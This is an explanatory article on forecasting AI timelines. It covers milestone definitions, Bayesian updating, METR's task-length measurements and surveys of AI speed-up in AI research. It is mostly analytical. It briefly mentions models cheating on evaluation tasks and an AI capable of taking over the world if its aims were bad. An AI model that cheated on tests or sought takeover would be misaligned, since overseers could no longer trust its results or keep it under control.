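# Indicators and signposts for updating beliefs about AI timelines

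## What a timeline forecast is and how an observation changes it

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some advanced level of ability or begin to change the world on a large scale. Researchers, AI companies, governments and amateur forecasters all make them because much planning depends on how much time is left. A research field or a regulator takes years to build, and a ten-year plan is a poor one if the event it prepares for comes in three.

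A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone. Forecasters often summarise the distribution by its median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone. Short timelines are forecasts that put most of the probability within a few years, and long timelines put most of it a decade or more away.

Evidence about AI arrives almost daily, including new models, test scores, company revenues and surveys of office workers. Forecasts have to change as evidence comes in, but most of it should change them little or not at all. Working out which observations should change a forecast, and by how much, takes careful definitions and a short calculation.

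### A spread of dates

In the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Most timeline forecasts have a similarly steep front and long tail, because such AI cannot arrive earlier than today but there is no limit to how late it can arrive.

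Ord also divided Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for anything later. On these numbers, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a 65% chance of being wrong.

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* group had pushed back its date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers had compared an old peak year with a newer median. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the mismatch made the change look bigger than it was.

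*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, gave fuller figures, with three dates from each author for a milestone called Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
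| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three agreed closely on how soon the milestone could come but disagreed widely on how late it could come. Their 10% dates are five months apart, and their 90% dates are forty years apart.

### What is supposed to arrive

A timeline forecast depends heavily on the milestone. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is a very high bar, and people tend to assume a lower one. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

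Transformative AI is a matter of effects on the world, and those depend on laws, investment and habit as well as on the technology. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, mostly forecasts narrower milestones that depend on what the AI can do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives each a test:

- Automated Coder: working alone, the AI coders must get as much done as the lab's human coders would with no AI at all, while using 5% of the lab's computing power.
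- Superhuman AI Researcher: a lab would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. On top of coding, this takes "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, at the level of the lab's top researcher.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

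Small changes in wording can shift survey answers by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for when every occupation could be automated. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, had earlier found a similar gap in a 2017 survey (2061 against 2138) and concluded that the respondents had not thought very hard about the questions. That seems right, since a machine better than people at every task should be able to do every job fairly soon afterwards, though some of the gap is probably noise.

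Other gaps arise because the forecasts are about different things. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Ord's median, from earlier in the year, was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. But Ord was forecasting AI that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad. The two forecasts conflict somewhat, but by less than the eleven years between 2027 and 2038.

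Forecasts can also be conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A treaty that halted large training runs would delay the actual date without changing these forecasts.

### Indicators and signposts

An indicator is a quantity that people can observe repeatedly and that is relevant to a timeline forecast. Leading indicators change before the milestone, and lagging indicators change only after the milestone has occurred or its effects have begun.

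*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises an interview in which Ajeya Cotra suggests a leading indicator. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, proposes tracking the share of code changes inside AI companies that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. If that share came close to 100%, people would have largely dropped out of the work before the change showed up in any national statistic. National productivity figures are a lagging indicator for the same milestone, because they average over a whole economy and come out months late.

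Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the milestone and on when the data is published. Widespread layoffs of programmers would probably come after an Automated Coder but could come years before a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra points out that companies usually announce test scores when they release a model, so a leading indicator for people inside the company may reach everyone else late.

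A signpost is stricter than an indicator. It is a specific observable event, with a threshold, a date and an implication for the forecast all fixed in advance. Kokotajlo came close to writing one at the end of 2025, in the notes to the AI Futures Project's model. He wrote that if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, that would be evidence for shorter timelines, and if it only doubled or grew less, that would be evidence for longer ones. To make this a full signpost, he would have had to add whose revenue counts and how far the median would move.

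### Warm water

Daily life can go on much as before even when a drastic change is near, so people who watch only daily life learn almost nothing until late. Many people nevertheless ignore all of these measures and conclude from daily life that nothing drastic can be near. In 2021 Karnofsky answered them by comparing the situation to water that has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit (21 to 66 Celsius). The water shows no sign of bubbling, but it will boil if it reaches 212 (100 Celsius).

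Karnofsky's real-world example was COVID-19. In January 2020 there were few infections, fewer deaths and no general feeling of emergency. Only the speed at which cases were growing was alarming. Some people extrapolated from that growth and correctly predicted full hospitals and closed schools.

The comparison shows that calm is weak evidence, because the surface would look calm whether the water was two minutes or twenty minutes from boiling. It does not show when the boil will come. For water, we can use a thermometer and we know the boiling point. For AI, Karnofsky hoped to track underlying quantities that change fairly regularly, such as the size and cost of models, and to argue that transformative AI becomes likely once they reach a certain point, but that point has to be estimated. Karnofsky did not trust the more obvious measure, how "impressive" AI systems are, because experts would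 fiercely dispute any scale for it. Machines played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell a cat from a dog, so their progress does not follow the order in which a child learns. Karnofsky's forecast at the time gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060, which is cautious by today's standards.

A lack of visible upheaval eventually becomes informative. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of visible upheaval by a certain year, they have to count each month without it as evidence against that forecast as the deadline approaches.

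### The arithmetic of an update

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The version that uses odds is the easiest to apply, and Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, sets it out as a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Yudkowsky's example is a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4 (a probability of about 43%), so a patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

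Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, which is odds of 1 to 3. A result then appears that the forecaster thinks had a 60% chance of appearing if the milestone will arrive by that date, and a 20% chance if it will not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 3, or 50%. A sceptic who began at 1 to 99 and accepts the same ratio ends at 3 to 99, about 3%. Two people can therefore agree completely on how strongly a result counts as evidence and still give very different probabilities afterwards. A second result with a ratio of 3 would raise the first forecaster's odds to 3 to 1, provided that it does not largely repeat the evidence from the first.

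The same method works on a whole distribution. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it for any number of hypotheses. You multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to total 100%. Here is the example again with the later years split in two (the numbers are invented).

| Arrival | Before | Chance of the result in this case | Product | After |
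|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 25% | 60% | 0.15 | 50% |
| 2029 to 2035 | 25% | 40% | 0.10 | 33% |
| Later, or never | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 17% |

One observation of fairly modest strength has moved the median seven years, from the end of 2035 to the end of 2028. Modest evidence can move a median this far when the distribution is flat around the middle, which is a good reason to look at the probabilities as well.

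An expected result changes a forecast little or not at all, however impressive it is. Suppose a model passes an examination that no machine had passed before, and the forecaster had thought this 95% likely whether the milestone was near or far. The ratio is 95 to 95, or 1, so the odds stay the same. If the two chances had differed but the forecaster had still given a pass 95% overall, the pass could have raised a 25% forecast to about 26% at most (25 divided by 0.95). A failure could have changed that forecast much more, because the forecaster had given it only a 5% chance.

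People with very different timelines often expect the same results, though in one forecasting survey, those who thought human-level AI would come before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than the rest. But as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues, a person can also hold long timelines while expecting fast progress on tests, because they think the tests are a poor proxy for the milestone. It names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. A score that both sides predicted can't settle this kind of disagreement.

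In August 2026, Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. That autumn, an estimate from METR implied a speedup of about 1.7, and Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Such a system must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so Lifland's median for the coder, previously January 2030, became at least two years earlier in under three months. An observation that improbable may also mean that the model behind the forecast was wrong, and the group spent part of its update looking for the fault.

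### Five answers to "what should we watch?"

Forecasters disagree about which observations would look different if the milestone were near. One camp extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can finish, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR publishes the best-known series of these measurements. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo called it the best single source of evidence, but admitted being nervous about relying on it so much.

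By August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a second quantity, how much AI speeds up the people who build it. It reasoned that one can roughly estimate the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide, but nobody knows what task length corresponds to one. Cotra also looks first at productivity inside the AI companies.

Revenue appeals to people who distrust both test scores and what staff say about their own output, because it measures what customers pay. The AI Futures Project also uses revenue as one of three methods.

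Many economists track how widely AI is used at work, as do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology". They think firms and institutions change slowly whatever the models can do, and that this determines how quickly AI has an effect.

The remaining answer is to define the milestone by particular abilities that current systems seem to lack. Forethought quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who framed it as AI that "learns on the job as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". A model could finish very long tasks and earn a lot of money without meeting that definition.

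## The view that the length of tasks AI can finish is the best guide

Most tests of AI go out of date too fast to help forecasters. A test that is hard this year is often nearly solved a year or two later, and its replacement uses a different scale. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the test scores of 2035's models, because nobody has yet written tests that would challenge them.

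METR avoids this problem by scoring every model in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that unit, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) therefore plots GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of two seconds, on the same graph as o3 (2025), with a horizon of nearly two hours.

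Many forecasters want to know when AI could take over the work of programmers and researchers at an AI company, and METR's tasks are samples of that kind of work, which the model has to finish without help. The horizon has also grown at a fairly regular rate since 2019, so forecasters can extrapolate it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) maintained Kokotajlo's earlier view that the trend, despite its flaws, is the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) rated METR's software tests among the hardest and best available, and considered human working time the most useful way to make the scores intuitive.

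### How METR measures a time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a trading simulator run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. The measurement has five steps.

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (a kind of average that one very slow attempt cannot distort much). Where METR has no usable timings, it relies on an expert's estimate.
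2. The model attempts each task several times with the same instructions as the people. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it passes 80% is the 80% horizon.
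5. METR repeats this for many models and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues write the curve like this:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. With natural logarithms, the formula means that the odds of success are (h/t) to the power β.

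Suppose a model gets the success rates in the middle column below (the numbers are invented). A curve with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 fits them well.

| Task length | Observed success | Fitted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 52% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 6% |

When β is 1, the odds of success are *h* divided by *t*. A 15-minute task has odds of 60 to 15, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of success. So this model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If another model comes out a year later with a 50% horizon of four hours, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months.

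People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once.

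The people METR times are also new to the work. In Kwa and colleagues' test of real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A task rated at two hours could therefore take someone who knows the code only 7 to 24 minutes.

### From one hour to 27

The first five rows below are estimates that METR published in January 2026, and the last is the figure Cotra gave in March.

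| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

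When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon was doubling every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days (107 to 161) on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days. Part of the drop from 165 to 131 days came from the change in tasks, because the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

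*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR also set tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

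Most of the speed-up from the original seven months to 3.6 months was already in METR's data in January. The newer figure is about 110 days, which lies between the two figures METR published that month for recent models, so it isn't evidence that progress suddenly doubled in speed that autumn.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon goes up together and the slope barely changes. In late November the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human timings (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a plausible systematic error in the timings could raise or lower them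 by a factor of 2.3. The analyst could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the slope.

### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

METR can find the task length at which a model fails half the time only if it has tasks that the model fails. Once a model solves nearly every task, the curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the crossing point a long way.

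The intervals in the table show this. With the old suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. Adding more long tasks brought that down to 2.3 times, but the interval for the next Opus model was wide again, with an upper limit twelve times its lower limit. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so it relied largely on estimates for the part of the scale that mattered most. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the next six months, its public series could hardly distinguish between the strongest models.

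Adding longer tasks solves this but raises another difficulty. In October, two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reanalysed results for 26 models on the January suite in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The time a task takes humans was a good predictor of its difficulty for AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it predicted almost nothing. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they saw no reason why tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the January suite, should continue the same pattern. The next few doublings could be unusually easy or unusually hard.

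### Cotra's forecast and its revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours in case the recent, faster trend was real.

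By 5 March Cotra thought this much too low. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so more than a third of the growth she expected for the year, measured in hours, seemed to have arrived by February. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the interval was so wide, and was more impressed by the raw results. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

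Her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 stayed at 10%. Other forecasters had told her in January that this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again. Full automation would still need research judgement and creativity, which the coding results did not show. But for the first time she could see no solid trend that would rule out full automation by that date.

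METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her March revision, so the January forecast has done well so far as a prediction of the number METR would publish. The March forecast is harder to score because it was about tasks like those in the old suite, and the 27 hours comes from harder ones. Still, Cotra based her revision on a model whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the published figure has not borne out the revision.

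### Which horizon would be enough?

Forecasters can use a trend in task length to predict a date only if they know what length to wait for, and nobody knows what that length is. Kwa and colleagues used one working month, about 167 hours. New employees often start to be useful after about that long, so an AI that can finish month-long tasks might be able to pick up the background to a job as a new employee does. They expected AI to reach this length around mid-2029 on the trend since 2019. It could do so in 2027 or even late 2026 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

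Kokotajlo had set a much higher requirement for an Automated Coder, an 80% horizon of three years. In early 2026 he cut it to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A cut that large after one model shows that the requirement is a rough judgement. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time to four months at that time, and his median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

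Defenders of this view reply that, because growth is exponential, even large errors in the required task length change the forecast fairly little. Three years of work is 36 times as long as one month of work, but that is only a little over five doublings. These would take about 19 months at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or three years at one every seven months. A tenfold error in the measurements themselves would shift the forecast by about a year at the current rate. This is a good answer to someone who expects transformative AI in 2060, since no reasonable choice of threshold would explain the gap, but it helps less in choosing between 2028 and 2030.

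### A straight line or an upward bend

For Kokotajlo's own median date to hold, the doublings have to get faster. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about an hour, and reaching 2,000 hours from there takes eleven doublings. At a steady four months each, that would take until late 2029, more than a year after his median.

Forecasters disagree about whether AI's task horizon will keep doubling at a fixed rate. *AI 2027* drew a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One reason to expect this is that an AI able to do anything a person can do would have no upper limit on task length, and a horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes unlimited. Cotra suggested another reason, which is that most year-long projects can be split into shorter tasks for different people. If agents could reliably handle tasks of 80 hours or so, teams of them might make progress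 on projects of almost any size, and measured horizons would rise sharply. She doubted that this would work completely, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

METR, however, found that a steady exponential fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 better than a hyperbola, whose growth rate rises over time. GPT-5 also disappointed some who expected such an acceleration. It had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's tasks at the time, and a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which required four hours by the end of 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was possible by that August. He found instead that progress was faster in 2025 than in 2024, with a doubling time of about 135 days rather than 185, but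 that there had been no very large jump.

Others expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies had used up the quick gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). November's figure shows no sign of that yet. Growth has clearly been faster since 2024, but a single increase to a new constant rate would explain this about as well as a rate that keeps rising.

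The next year of data may not show whether the trend is accelerating. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches about 270 hours after a year. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches about 390 hours. METR's confidence intervals have been far too wide to distinguish those two results. After two years, the steady trend gives about 2,700 hours and the accelerating one about 37,000, and after three years the accelerating one goes to infinity.

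### When the 50% and 80% horizons diverge

For years, the choice of success rate seemed to matter little to the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but had almost the same doubling time, 204 days compared with 207. GPT-5 fitted this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

In February 2026, however, METR initially estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 14. In the formula, β was about half its value in the worked example, so success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. The model could sometimes do very long tasks but still failed one in five tasks of about an hour.

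Some of this gap may come from the way METR fits its curves. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting on 3 March, and two days later Cotra gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though anything from no change to 50% longer was possible. An adjustment of that size would not bring the ratio back to 5. METR still expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar so far.

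Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on the work. A mathematician who can check proofs can tolerate a model that fails half the time and run it again, but a company that wants to replace its programmers needs reliable work, which is a good reason for Kokotajlo to set his requirement at 80%. The 80% horizon is also better measured for the strongest models, because it falls among shorter tasks, most of which METR has timed people doing.

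## The view that AI's contribution to AI research matters most

A time horizon measures what a model can do on its own in a test, but not whether the model helps the people building the next one work faster. Some forecasters think this speedup matters more, because every later milestone comes out of AI research, so faster research brings them all sooner.

Suppose a milestone is two years away at the old pace of progress. If AI doubles the pace and it stays there, the milestone arrives in one year. If better models double the pace again after six months, it arrives in nine months, because the first six months cover one year of the old progress and the next three cover the other. A forecaster who extended the old trend would predict the milestone 15 months too late, and the error would be larger for more distant milestones.

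This indicator is harder to measure cleanly than a time horizon, because measuring how much AI is helping requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

### Four measures that sound alike

AI companies release several kinds of figures on how much AI contributes to their own work, and these are easy to confuse. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, and its latest ones vary widely.

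| Measure | What it describes | Latest figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Who writes the code | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Uplift per worker | How much faster people work with AI | About 12x, by the staff's own estimate (October 2026) |
| Share of research led by AI | Who directs the work | 26% (August 2026) |
| AI-attributable acceleration | How much faster the models improve because of AI | About 1.7x (October 2026) |

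The code figure, which comes from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, is a poor measure of speed. If a programmer spends half the day writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking it, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would make that person at most twice as fast. The amount of code is a poor measure too. The same filing put daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level, but nobody thinks Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast.

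The share of research led by AI is closer to what forecasters want to know. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the data series is short, and Anthropic's own models rated the work. The remaining three-quarters of the work may also be harder to hand over to AI than the first quarter.

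If AI makes researchers work four times as fast (a 4x "uplift"), the resulting acceleration in model progress is much less than 4x. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and part of AI progress comes from training on more computing power ("compute"), which faster researchers do not supply.

### The uplift model

The AI Futures Project's model of August 2026 uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. Its simplest form has three inputs: today's uplift, how fast uplift is growing, and what uplift would be at that milestone. The model assumes that AI's contribution, measured as uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

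months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. Other inputs give other dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
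|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.66 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | February 2030 |

The doubling time deserves at least as much attention as the size of today's uplift, which people argue about most. Raising today's uplift from 1.2x to 4x multiplies AI's contribution by 15 but brings the date forward by only 20 months. Doubling the doubling time would double the whole wait. The uplift at the milestone matters less. In the project's full model it is 32x, which the group thinks is a little high, and using that figure would add about three and a half months.

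The 4x coding uplift and its 3.5-month doubling time both come from Anthropic's staff surveys. Staff's average estimate of the uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model at the time, was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose more cautious values for both, partly because Greenblatt had privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, partly because colleagues thought uplift was growing more slowly.

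The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more of the coding. Kokotajlo's published median is November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives.

### Trials and surveys

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, and METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. The tools are now far better, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgement still matters because most of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own speed.

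METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and the latest AI tools. This time many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably made the measured speed-up too low, since the people who gained most from AI were the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

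The AI Futures Project interprets the results as a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the newer tools probably make developers faster by more than the raw data show.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

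Anthropic released the two models about four months apart. If uplift grew by 1.8x every four months, it would double in a little under five months, close to Kokotajlo's estimate. This evidence from people doing timed work gives the estimate some support, but it comes from one task with a clear score, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

Surveys are cheaper and reach more people. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and, separately, how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording.

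METR had expected a gap like this, because people use AI for things they would not otherwise do. For example, a researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard for their data in an hour. This would have taken far longer without AI, but it may not matter much to the project. Measuring value is more useful to a forecaster, since speeding up unimportant work does not bring the next model any nearer.

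Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven people reported gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

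The survey's median respondent put the value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.3 to 1, a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, getting from 2x to 20x would take 29 months instead of 21. The respondents expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which would be a sharp slowdown.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, and they use stronger models, some of which the public can't use. Two of the early surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents. According to a forum comment by wunan (*wunan's shortform*), one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) gave a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x for heavy users. A few very high answers had evidently pulled up the mean, and wunan suspected that the figures were inflated. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report,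 METR (2026) thought that the company's survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

By October the staff's estimate had reached about 12x for the most capable internal model. This came from informal polls in which people voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. If the true coding uplift were 12x, the simple model with a five-month doubling time would predict the Automated Coder's arrival in February 2027.

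The AI Futures Project has a good reply to the objection that self-reports exaggerate AI's contribution. Exaggeration by a constant factor does not affect the doubling time. If staff always report twice AI's real contribution, the reported and real figures still double at the same rate.

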